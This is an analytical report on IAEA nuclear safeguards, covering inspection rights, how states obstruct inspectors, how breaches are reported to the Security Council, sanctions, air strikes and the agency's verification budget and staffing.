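Supplier countries can make the Protocol a condition of nuclear trade, but they do not always do so. The US-Saudi cooperation agreement signed in July 2026 leaves it out, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026), although IAEA Director General Grossi said that parts of the arrangement came close to it. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reported that inspectors could arrive on as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Such short notice gives a state less time to clean up a declared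 plant before an inspection, but it does not help inspectors find undeclared plants.

### Obstruction within the rules

The simplest lawful way for a state to keep inspectors out is to decline the Protocol, which no state has to sign. A state can also reject individual inspectors. The Director General proposes each one by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to respond. It can also have an inspector removed later, and INFCIRC/153 does not require it to give a reason. Only "repeated refusal" that would impede inspections goes to the Board. A government can therefore turn away the specialists who know its programme best while admitting enough others to avoid referral. Iran did much the same in 2023, when it withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors.

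A state can also delay inspectors by being slow to issue visas. It must issue them "as quickly as possible", but this sets no deadline. The Protocol requires the state to issue a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within a month of the request.

Another dispute is over when a state must tell the agency about a new plant. INFCIRC/153 requires only that design information arrive "as early as possible" before nuclear material does, and leaves the deadline to the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules that each state negotiates with the agency. The original rule, Code 3.1, normally set the deadline at 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived, so a state could lawfully build an entire enrichment plant in secret and announce it half a year before starting it up. In 1992 the Board adopted a modified Code 3.1, which requires the information as soon as the state decides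 to build.

Iran accepted the modified code in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one, saying its parliament had never ratified the change. The agency replied that a state cannot do this alone. Paragraph 39 of INFCIRC/153 supports the agency, since it provides for changes to these arrangements "by agreement between the Agency and the State". The dispute matters because building a plant without telling the agency breaches the modified code as soon as construction is under way, but does not breach the old one at that stage.

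Under paragraph 76 of INFCIRC/153, a state that decides "unusual circumstances" require it to limit access for longer must promptly agree with the agency on another way for inspectors to do their work. A state may not simply suspend inspections under this clause. Iran nonetheless told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable, the IAEA (2026) reported. By September, inspectors had done no work on the ground there for over six months, according to Diario Libre's *Grossi insta a la comunidad internacional a reafirmar su compromiso* (2026).

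### How hidden sites come to light

A right of access is useful only if inspectors know which place to name. Environmental sampling gives them physical evidence, because handling uranium or plutonium releases microscopic particles that settle on walls, ducts and floors and are very hard to clean away. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in individual particles. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 5 per cent and a swab contains particles enriched to 60 per cent, inspectors can ask the operator to explain the discrepancy. The particles do not show how much material there was, though, and imported second-hand equipment can carry traces of another country's programme.

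The agency uses commercial satellite images to monitor places that inspectors cannot enter. Analysts look for new tunnels, power lines, cooling equipment or fences, and compare what they find with the state's declarations, trade records and scientific publications. In 2025 the agency bought more than 2,800 images and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A reactor is hard to hide from a satellite, but the agency is unlikely to find a small centrifuge plant without a tip.

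Such tips often come from the intelligence services of member states. Article VIII of the IAEA's Statute provides that each member "should make available" information that would, "in the judgement of the member", be helpful. Governments that object to the practice point to the second phrase, which lets suppliers decide what to pass on. The suppliers are often rivals of the accused state and may refuse to let it see the documents. Some of the material has been false. In 2003 the agency found that papers purporting to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries. Objectors also read paragraph 73 narrowly. It refers to information from the state and from routine inspections, so they argue that a foreign agency's photographs cannot justify a special inspection.

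The narrow reading is weak because paragraph 73 requires a judgment about whether the state's information is adequate, and nobody can judge that without comparing it with something else. If inspectors could use only what the state told them, a state that hid a plant completely would never give them grounds to look for it. The objection about fabrication is much stronger, but the Niger case suggests a practical answer. Inspectors can use intelligence to decide where to look, but they should base their reports to the Board on what they have checked themselves. This works only while they have access, because if a state shuts them out, the Board may have little except the intelligence.

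### The state-level approach

There is a related dispute over how the agency divides its effort. It used to apply much the same checklist to every plant of a given type, so much of the inspection work took place in countries with large and well-documented industries, such as Japan, Canada and Germany. Under the state-level approach, analysts look at the country as a whole and estimate how long each possible route to bomb material would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) groups the routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. The agency focuses most on short routes and those involving plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing.

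Russia led the objections when the Secretariat extended this approach after 2012. Critics feared that officials would be lenient with countries they trusted and strict with others, based on political impressions or intelligence from rival states, and that the staff were changing the system without the Board's authority. The Secretariat answers that the approach creates no new rights or duties. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency must already concentrate on material that could readily be made into a bomb, and paragraph 81 lists features of a country's nuclear industry that should affect how often inspectors come. To make its estimates less subjective, the agency now uses standard processing times for a model secret plant, which experts from thirteen countries, including Russia and Brazil, helped to define. The European Union supports the approach.

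By mid-2025 the agency had applied its revised method to 45 states, and for almost all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. But all 45 had a Protocol in force and had already received the broader conclusion, so the agency has yet to use the method in the countries where charges of bias are most likely. Even with standard processing times, analysts must still decide which outside information to believe.

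## How a breach is found and reported to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure when inspectors find something that a state cannot explain. Inspectors "shall" report any noncompliance to the Director General, who "shall thereupon" send the report to the Board of Governors. The Board must call on the state to remedy at once any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred". It must also report the noncompliance to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Journalists and diplomats usually call this last step a referral, although the Board continues to deal with the case.

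Read literally, the paragraph leaves the Board to decide only whether there is noncompliance. Governments have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance. The agency's glossary describes it as a state's violation of a safeguards agreement, but this does not settle how serious the violation has to be.

### Before the Board hears of a case

*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) describes a slower and more diplomatic process than the one in the Statute. Inspectors first raise a problem with the plant's operator or the national regulator. If they get no good answer, they take it to their superiors and eventually to the head of the safeguards department, a Deputy Director General whose post the Statute does not mention. Every month the Deputy gives the Director General a list of discrepancies and anomalies. Most are minor, such as equipment failures, so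 someone has to judge which ones matter. The first gap between what North Korea had reported and what inspectors found was 60 grams. Only a gap of more than 100 grams formally counted as a discrepancy, and the staff debated the matter before telling the Director General.

The Director General may then call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or visit the capital. These private talks let a state correct an honest mistake without embarrassment, and they protect the agency if its inspectors are wrong. They also give a state that is cheating time to prepare an explanation.

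If talks fail, the Director General decides how to word the report to the Board. Until 2003 these reports used the word "noncompliance". That year the United States pressed Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, to use it about Iran, hoping this would oblige the Board to report Iran to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding of noncompliance yet. The agency's lawyers advised ElBaradei that he could choose whether to use the word, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same as "noncompliance". According to Findlay's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (2016), the staff had not used the word in any later case by then.

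This leaves the political judgement to the Board, but it also let Iran claim that reporting it to the Council in 2006 was unlawful because inspectors had never concluded that there was any noncompliance. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the safeguards department, rejected this in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. He pointed out that the 2004 report on Libya did not use the word "noncompliance" either, though Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme.

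### Two texts with different tests

INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, does not contain the word "noncompliance". Under paragraph 19, the Board "may" make the reports described in Article XII.C of the Statute if inspectors are "not able to verify" that the state has diverted none of the material it must keep under safeguards. It must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, neither of which the Statute requires.

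The two tests can give different results. Suppose a laboratory irradiates a few grams of uranium without declaring it. The state has broken its agreement, and the Board could call this noncompliance under Article XII.C. But if the state opens the laboratory and inspectors account for all the uranium, they can verify that there was no diversion, so paragraph 19 does not apply. Paragraph 19 does cover a state that locks inspectors out of a storeroom, even if that state has diverted nothing.

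Experts also disagree about the change from "shall" to "may". Findlay takes it as a sign of flexibility, whereas the procedure in the Statute is automatic. Carlson disagrees, citing a history of the negotiations that American participants compiled in 1984. According to that history, the negotiators expected that proof of diversion would be rare and wanted the Board to be able to report a state on strong suspicion. On this reading, "may" gives the Board an extra power but does not allow it to withhold a finding from the Council.

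Carlson's reading is more convincing, because negotiators who were worried about lack of proof had no reason to weaken the duty to report. But in practice the Board has discretion on either reading, because it can decline to make a finding if it does not want to report a state. Neither text sets a deadline for reporting a finding.

Article III.B.4 of the Statute provides another route. It requires the agency to notify the Security Council of matters within the Council's competence, and nobody has to establish a breach first. Findlay suggests that the Board could use this article when suspicion is strong but the evidence is incomplete, or when a state leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build weapons.

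Governors have also used this article to guide their findings of noncompliance. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, explained in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* that they have mainly asked whether a breach has implications for peace and security, and so whether the Council needs to know. They have needed only grounds to suspect that a state wanted the capacity to build a bomb, not proof that it meant to build one.

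A state cannot use arbitration to delay the process, because paragraph 22 of INFCIRC/153 excludes disputes about the Board's findings under paragraph 19 and about any action the Board takes as a result.

### How the Board votes

The Board tries to reach consensus and takes a majority vote only if that fails. Findlay compared the votes on Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011, and found that support had steadily declined. The finding against North Korea received 28 votes in favour, the one against Iran 22, and the one against Syria 17, less than half of the 35-member Board.

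Findlay saw this as evidence that the Board was becoming more political. His later article added other possible reasons: the cases had become more technical, the evidence was often ambiguous, and accused states such as Iran and Syria had begun to support each other. Governors who did not want to take sides could abstain.

Four votes on four countries are weak evidence of a trend, and support has since recovered somewhat. A finding against Iran received 19 votes in June 2025. In September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report that finding to the Council, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against. The remaining member could not vote because it was behind with its payments, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

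### The agency's own penalties

Article XII.C also lets the agency itself penalize a state that does not correct its breach within a reasonable time. The Board can cut or suspend assistance from the agency or another member state, and ask for material and equipment back. The General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

These penalties have little effect on a state that can build a bomb, because such a state usually has its own uranium, centrifuges or reactors, or has bought them secretly. Cutting assistance mostly affects work in fields such as medicine and agriculture. Suspension takes away a state's vote at the IAEA but doesn't shut down its nuclear plants.

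The penalties can also backfire by prompting a state to leave the agency, as North Korea did in June 1994, days after the Board suspended most of the agency's assistance to it. Leaving the IAEA does not by itself end inspections, because under paragraph 26 of INFCIRC/153 a safeguards agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a state angry enough to leave the agency may leave the treaty too. Findlay says the Board has therefore tended to report states to the Security Council instead of using its own penalties.

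### The cases so far

The table shows when each breach happened and how long the agency took to deal with it. Most of the dates for first reports to the Board come from Findlay.

| State | Breach | Came to light | First report to the Board | Finding of noncompliance | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1980s to 1991 | 1991 | July 1991 | July 1991 | July 1991 |
| Romania | 1985 | 1992 | June 1992, oral only | June 1992 | June 1992, for information |
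| North Korea | From 1992 | 1992 | June 1992 | April 1993 | April 1993 |
| Libya | 1980s to 2003 | December 2003 | February 2004 | March 2004 | March 2004, for information |
| Iran, first finding | 1980s to 2003 | 2002 | September 2002 | September 2005 | February 2006 |
| South Korea | About 1980 to 2000 | 2004 | August 2004 | None | None |
| Egypt | 1980s to 2003 | 2004 | September 2004 | None | None |
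| Syria | Up to 2007 | 2007–2008 | November 2008 | June 2011 | June 2011 |
| Iran, second finding | Probably before 2004 | From 2019 | 2019 | June 2025 | September 2026 |

Carlson counts six cases, including only states that the Board found in noncompliance. Findlay also includes states whose violations the staff reported to the Board without such a finding, which adds South Korea and Egypt and brings his count to eight. Neither count includes India or Pakistan. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify the fuel at one reactor in each country, but he made clear that neither country had broken its agreement, and both later accepted additional safeguards.

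**Romania** reported its own breach. After Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship fell, the new government invited inspectors to examine its predecessor's nuclear work, and they learned that a laboratory had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The problem had been resolved by the time the Director General spoke to the Board, but the Board still reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only", signalling that it wanted no action.

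**Libya** announced in December 2003 that it was giving up a secret weapons programme. Three months later the Board found it in noncompliance and praised its cooperation in the same resolution. The Board reported the case to the Security Council for information only. Goldschmidt stresses how mild the consequences were for Libya. In April 2004 the Council's president welcomed the country's decision, and the United States lifted some of its sanctions. By January 2008 Libya had a seat on the Council.

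**South Korea** discovered in June 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring it. It reported this to the agency. The amounts were tiny, including less than a gram of plutonium, and the government said it had not known about the work. But inspectors reported that officials had at first taken steps that looked like concealment. The Board expressed serious concern in a chairman's statement but adopted no resolution. Goldschmidt thinks politics played a large part. The Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse, and South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's weapons.

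**Egypt** came to the agency's attention through published papers that described undeclared nuclear work. Its undeclared material included 67 kg of a uranium compound, 3 kg of uranium metal and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists had irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. Egypt said it had misunderstood its obligations for small amounts of material used in research. The Board again settled for a statement by its chairman. The agency was still checking Egypt's declarations at the time, but according to Goldschmidt the agency's annual reports for the next few years did not mention the country.

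**Syria** was much less cooperative. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour that the agency later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited in 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused them access to other suspected sites, where workers had levelled the ground and removed large containers soon after the agency asked to visit. The Board did not find Syria in breach until June 2011, and reported it to the Council in the same resolution.

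### Should reporting be automatic?

To give the Board less room to avoid a finding, Goldschmidt proposed that any special report on a single state should count as a report of noncompliance unless it explicitly says otherwise. The Board could still decide that a minor case did not justify a formal finding, but it could no longer cite the staff's wording as a reason. He also wanted the Board to retroactively find South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance and report both to the Council for information only.

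The strongest support for his case is the comparison between South Korea and Romania. Both countries had separated very small amounts of plutonium, told the agency themselves, and cooperated afterwards. Romania's breach was, if anything, less worrying, because the government responsible had since fallen. Yet the Board reported Romania to the Security Council and did not report South Korea. The Board had already made reports for information only, so it could have reported South Korea that way without punishing it.

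One objection to Goldschmidt's rule is that it would tempt staff to bury serious breaches in their annual safeguards report. He thinks this unlikely, because the agency would be badly discredited if it were later found to have played down a secret programme.

Goldschmidt's proposal would do less to speed up a contested case. The Board took 31 months after the first report to make a finding against Syria, and three years in the first Iranian case. Under his proposal, the November 2008 report on Syria would have counted as a report of noncompliance, but governors would still have had to vote on it, and even in 2011 only 17 supported the finding. He also argued that the Board should give Syria 30 days to admit inspectors and then request a special inspection, which it did not do. Such a request might have led to a finding sooner, since a refusal would itself have been grounds for one.

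Findlay thinks the Board and the staff need room to improvise, because no two cases have been alike and most evidence is ambiguous. Jenkins defends the delay in reporting Iran on similar grounds. In late 2003 the Board held back because Iran had promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. The South Korean case also supports their view, since the agency later concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. But this flexibility has also let Iran cite South Korea and Egypt as evidence of selective treatment, and the Board does not publish a reasoned judgement that would answer the charge.

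In a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), Carlson called for a common understanding of "noncompliance". He describes it as a "material breach", the violation of a provision essential to the purpose of the agreement. Diversion would qualify, and so would a refusal to cooperate that prevents inspectors from doing their work, which fits Syria well. A state that failed to declare material would have to satisfy the IAEA that the failure had nothing to do with diversion.

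The smaller cases are harder to fit into a definition. Carlson says that failing to declare an enrichment plant would normally point to diversion, and South Korea had failed to declare the facilities for its enrichment experiments. To excuse this failure, the Board would have to decide that a laboratory was too small to count, which is the kind of judgement a definition was supposed to make unnecessary. Jenkins also warns that a majority of governors could use a precise definition to let a serious violation pass because the drafters had not foreseen it.

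A looser understanding would still be useful if it made the Board explain its decisions. The Board could say openly that it had weighed the amount of material, any concealment, the state's cooperation and signs of military involvement. Governments could then compare cases, and the Board would find it harder to excuse a friendly state for something it had condemned elsewhere.

The longest gap between a finding and a report was 15 months, after the Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025. Neither a definition nor Goldschmidt's rule would have prevented this delay, because the Board had already made its finding. Russia, China and Iran said the report had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). However, Article XII.C had obliged the Board to make the report ever since the finding. A deadline of, say, 30 days would have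 prevented the delay, but it would also have stopped the Board from holding back a report while diplomats negotiated.

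## What the Security Council and individual states can do after a report

A Board of Governors report that a state has breached its obligations has no automatic legal effect. The state's obligations stay the same, and the UN Charter does not require the Security Council to vote on the matter. The Council imposed no measures on Romania or Libya, and the Board had not wanted any. It also never adopted a resolution on Syria's nuclear breach. The Council can act without a report, because its powers depend on its own judgement of danger and not on a finding of noncompliance.

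### Powers under Chapter VII

Chapter VII of the Charter gives the Council its powers of coercion. Before using them, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter does not define a threat, so this determination is a political decision.

The Council can then impose sanctions under Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. In nuclear cases, the Council has mostly banned sales of nuclear and missile equipment, frozen the assets of named people and companies, and stopped officials from travelling. Article 42 allows military action if the Council considers such measures inadequate, even if it has not tried them first. The Charter's drafters expected governments to place forces at the Council's disposal, but none ever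 signed the necessary agreement, so the Council can only authorise willing states to fight. Resolutions on sanctions often cite Article 41 by number so that no government can claim them as permission to use force.

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members must carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter duties override their duties under other treaties. The Council can therefore forbid things that a safeguards agreement permits. Iran's agreement set no limit on enrichment, but from 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment.

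The Council can also give inspectors rights that no safeguards agreement contains. After the 1991 Gulf War, Resolution 687 required Iraq to let inspectors into any place they named and to accept the removal or destruction of its weapons-related equipment. Iraq had just lost the war and was under a trade embargo. A state in a stronger position could refuse the same demands, and inspectors would then have a better legal claim to enter but no additional means of getting in.

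A Chapter VII resolution passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it; an abstention is not a veto. A permanent member may vote even when the case concerns itself or an ally, because the Charter's rule that parties to a dispute must abstain does not cover Chapter VII. Sponsors often weaken the text before the vote to avoid a veto, so the veto also affects resolutions that pass.

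### Who watches the sanctions

Governments have to enforce UN sanctions through their own customs offices, banks and courts. The Council usually sets up a sanctions committee of all fifteen members to supervise this enforcement. The committee decides which people and companies to list, considers requests for exemptions and collects governments' reports on what they have done. It works by consensus, so even an elected member can block a listing.

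A panel of experts, typically specialists in finance, shipping, customs and weapons technology, traces cargoes and front companies and reports to the committee. The UN Secretary-General appoints the panel's members after consulting the committee, and a government can leave a panel without members by objecting to every candidate.

Panels are also easier to stop than the sanctions they monitor. Sanctions normally stay in force until the Council votes to lift them, which any permanent member can veto. A panel's mandate usually expires after about a year unless the Council renews it, so a single veto can end the panel. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea in March 2024, and the UN lost its independent investigators although the sanctions stayed in force.

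### Fixing the consequences in advance

Goldschmidt wanted the Council to settle the consequences of a breach before it knew which state would commit one. He proposed two binding resolutions under Chapter VII that would name no country:

- If a state gave notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty after a finding of noncompliance, its notice would count as a threat to international peace. The state would have to surrender all the material and equipment it had received under its safeguards agreement.
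- If a state in noncompliance did not cooperate "fully and proactively" with the IAEA, it would have to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and other sensitive fuel work temporarily.

These resolutions would make it harder for a permanent member to protect an ally with its veto. At present, it can block a new resolution. If the obligation already existed, that member would need nine votes and the consent of all the other permanent members to remove it. The snapback in Resolution 2231 applied this idea only to Iran.

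The Council has adopted neither proposal. It does make general rules, as in Resolution 1540 (2004), which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. It addressed withdrawal from the treaty much more mildly in Resolution 1887 (September 2009), promising to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay and encouraging exporters to reserve the right to demand their goods back.

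The most likely explanation is that the permanent members want to decide each case themselves. Jenkins, writing for the Arms Control Association, observed that the leading members of the IAEA's Board had all shown they valued this freedom, and that the same governments instruct delegates to both the Board and the Council. Many states without nuclear weapons would also object to permanent rules written by a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes.

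Another difficulty with Goldschmidt's second resolution is that someone must decide whether a state is cooperating fully. If the Council decides, a permanent member could veto the finding. If the Board decides, its vote could shut down a country's enrichment industry, which might make governors even more hesitant to find noncompliance. A general resolution would still help in a clear case, such as the expulsion of all inspectors.

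### Acting without the Council

Governments do not need the Council's permission to stop trading with a country. The United States has used this freedom most. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed the Symington and Glenn amendments, which under certain conditions cut off American aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology. Later laws added penalties for foreign companies and banks. A European bank that does business with a sanctioned country can lose access to the American financial system, so a national law can affect much more than American trade.

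Suppliers can also refuse to sell. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, members should not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state while the Board is considering a report by IAEA staff that the state is in breach. Suppliers can therefore act before the Board makes a finding. The guidelines are not legally binding, but members apply them through their own export laws. The guidelines do little against a state that smuggles components or makes its own.

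Some governments have used sabotage. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes the campaign during the Second World War against Germany's supply of heavy water, a material for reactors. The Allies attacked the Norwegian plant that made it, and saboteurs sank the ferry when Germany tried to ship the remaining heavy water home in 1944. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges in Iran. Sabotage lets a government deny its part, but it does not oblige the target to admit inspectors or change its plans.

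The most drastic option is an air strike. Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at the Iraqi enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing UN inspections. Governments have also planned strikes without carrying them out. According to Fuhrmann, Indira Gandhi approved and then called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant.

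The Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation, and most governments do not accept that a distant nuclear threat justifies force in self-defence. The Council unanimously condemned the Osiraq raid, but Fuhrmann notes that few leaders criticised the attack on Syria.

### Deterring a start and stopping a programme

Wallensteen and Bekaj (2025) concluded in *Preventing Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* that sanctions alone rarely achieve their aims. But counting only sanctioned programmes can understate the effect of sanctions, because a government that expects them may never start a programme.

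Miller (2014) tested this idea in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, using a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nuclear sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He argued that the American threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law. From then on, states that depended on the United States for trade or security had much to lose and mostly did not start weapons programmes. The governments that did start them were isolated and had little to lose, so sanctions on them usually failed.

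Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. Eight depend on the United States and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other two go ahead and continue even after sanctions are imposed. The imposed sanctions have a success rate of zero out of two, although the threat of sanctions stopped eight of the ten governments.

The timing fits Miller's argument. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple in the decades after, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. But the decline may also have had other causes. The main suppliers agreed on common export rules in the 1970s, and many more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same period. States that depend on the United States also often have its military protection, which gives them less reason to want a bomb. There are too few programmes to separate these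 causes cleanly with statistics. The case studies are better evidence that threats mattered, because they follow what governments did under pressure.

They also show that a programme already under way can sometimes be stopped. In his doctoral thesis, Miller concluded from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can halt a programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. The threat gives such a state new information, whereas a state that expected sanctions from the start has already decided that it can bear them.

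Most states that the Board reports to the Council have already been working in secret for years. If Miller is right, the Council usually sanctions the governments least likely to yield, and any success sanctions have is with countries the Board never had to discuss.

A threat of sanctions also needs a credible promise to lift or withhold them if the state complies. Miller argued in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, that the United States had made this promise less credible. Eight years after Libya gave up its weapons programme, the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew Libya's government, and in 2018 it reimposed sanctions on Iran while Iran was complying with the nuclear deal. Miller proposed faster relief and closer involvement of Congress in such deals, so that a later government would be less likely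 to abandon them. His statistics end in 2000, before most of the damage he describes, so the threat may deter less now than it did in the period they cover.

### What the evidence on air strikes shows

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. Past violent conflict between the two states was positively associated with attacking or considering an attack (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006), a result unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues got the same numbers when they reran the analysis in 2020, but they did not check how Fuhrmann and Kreps had classified the cases.

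They also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Fuhrmann's own historical account makes this less certain. Indian officials held back from bombing Kahuta partly because they feared condemnation, and George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". The data set includes attacks that governments considered but did not carry out, so if fear of condemnation stops a plan at the last moment, the data may largely miss that effect. The data set also probably omits plans that are still secret.

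Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme, and that wartime strikes were less effective because bombers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The peacetime finding is based on two raids, on Osiraq in Iraq and on a site in Syria.

Even the effect of the Osiraq raid is disputed. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argued in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid prompted Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. But Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) pointed out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that France stopped helping Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid.

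They doubted that a strike on Iran would work as well as those on Iraq and Syria. Those two countries had each concentrated their work at one site and relied on foreign help, while Iran had spread out its plants, might have secret ones and could rebuild with its own engineers. They also thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Israel and Iran had already exchanged direct fire in 2024 when Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, so the attack does not contradict their theory.

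The results so far support doubts about the effectiveness of air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. *Better Than Nothing Deals*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that air attacks could destroy enrichment plants, but that destroying the whole programme would require ground troops. The strikes reduced what Iran could do, but inspectors also lost access to the main sites, which left outsiders knowing less about the programme.

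Strikes might still discourage other countries from starting weapons programmes. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) suggested that Iran might try again because it had already invested so much, but that other governments would now have to weigh the military risk. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) adds some support, since Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly did not protect it, and the country became less secure as that ability grew between 2023 and 2025. But Iran's leaders responded to the danger of attack by quietly advancing weapons work while trying to lower tensions. Another government could do the same and hide its programme better, or decide it must finish a bomb before anyone attacks.

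## Money, inspectors and workload

The IAEA budgeted €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. This covers inspections and support for them, such as laboratories, cameras and satellite images. The amount was the same in 2025 and is planned to stay the same in 2027. It is about two euro cents a year for each person on earth. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* gives the UN's regular budget for that year, and the IAEA's verification budget is only 5 or 6 per cent of it, depending on the exchange rate.

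The table breaks down the 2026 verification figures, in millions of euros, from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The last column shows money the agency hopes to raise from donors but may not receive in full.

| Purpose | Regular budget | Voluntary money sought |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in Iran | 10.5 | 0 |
| Safeguards in all other countries | 58.2 | 1.4 |
| Inspection equipment | 25.0 | 8.7 |
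| Computer systems and security | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Information analysis, including satellite images | 14.4 | 5.2 |
| Laboratory analysis of samples | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Planning, training and special projects | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Monitoring Iran's promises under the 2015 deal | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Readiness to return to North Korea | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| **Total (rounded separately)** | **171.4** | **40.2** |

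The agency also wanted €11.1 million from donors for long-term investment in verification. For 2027 it is seeking less, €34.9 million for running costs and €6.8 million for investment.

Work on individual countries, including inspections, accounts for €68.6 million, or 40 per cent, of the regular verification budget. About two-thirds of that is for work on countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, such as Japan, Canada and Germany. Countries with a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol in force, such as Brazil and Saudi Arabia, account for €6.7 million, excluding Iran.

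Iran alone accounts for 15 per cent of the money for individual countries, although it is one of 190 states under safeguards. The agency published this budget in July 2025, when the 2015 nuclear deal was still formally in force, and planned to spend another €7 million on monitoring Iran's commitments under the deal. Donors were to provide two-thirds of that. If they had met every request, Iran would have accounted for about 8 per cent of all running costs for verification.

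The IAEA spends about €1.2 million a year on North Korea, although it has no inspectors there. The money pays for training, expertise and plans for a return under different scenarios.

These figures exclude help in kind. The IAEA reported that 23 countries and the European Commission supported 281 research and development tasks for safeguards in the year to June 2025. A network of 26 qualified laboratories analyses samples, and governments let the IAEA train inspectors at their nuclear plants.

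### Inspectors are a minority of the staff

The safeguards department employs chemists, technicians, programmers and analysts as well as inspectors, and published totals often mix inspectors with other staff. The agency's 2025 safeguards report gives no total for inspectors. Carlson and John Tilemann, a former Australian diplomat at the IAEA, wrote of "some 800 highly trained IAEA inspectors" in a September 2026 Korea Times column, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*.

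The figure of 800 inspectors is probably too high. By the usual figure, inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, which would be fewer than 18 days each for 800 people. Recruitment also points to a smaller force. The introductory course for inspectors lasts six months, and the two most recent groups had 11 people each. At 22 recruits a year, replacing 800 inspectors would take 36 years. With 300 inspectors, each would spend about 47 days a year in the field, and replacement would take 14 years. The figure of 800 better fits the staff of the whole safeguards department.

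In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other verification visits, according to the IAEA. It made them at the 1,300 or so facilities and other locations under safeguards. Combined with the field days for 2023, this gives rough averages:

- 11 field days a year for each site;
- fewer than 5 field days for each visit, so two inspectors would have little more than two days each;
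- €132,000 a year for each site from the regular verification budget.

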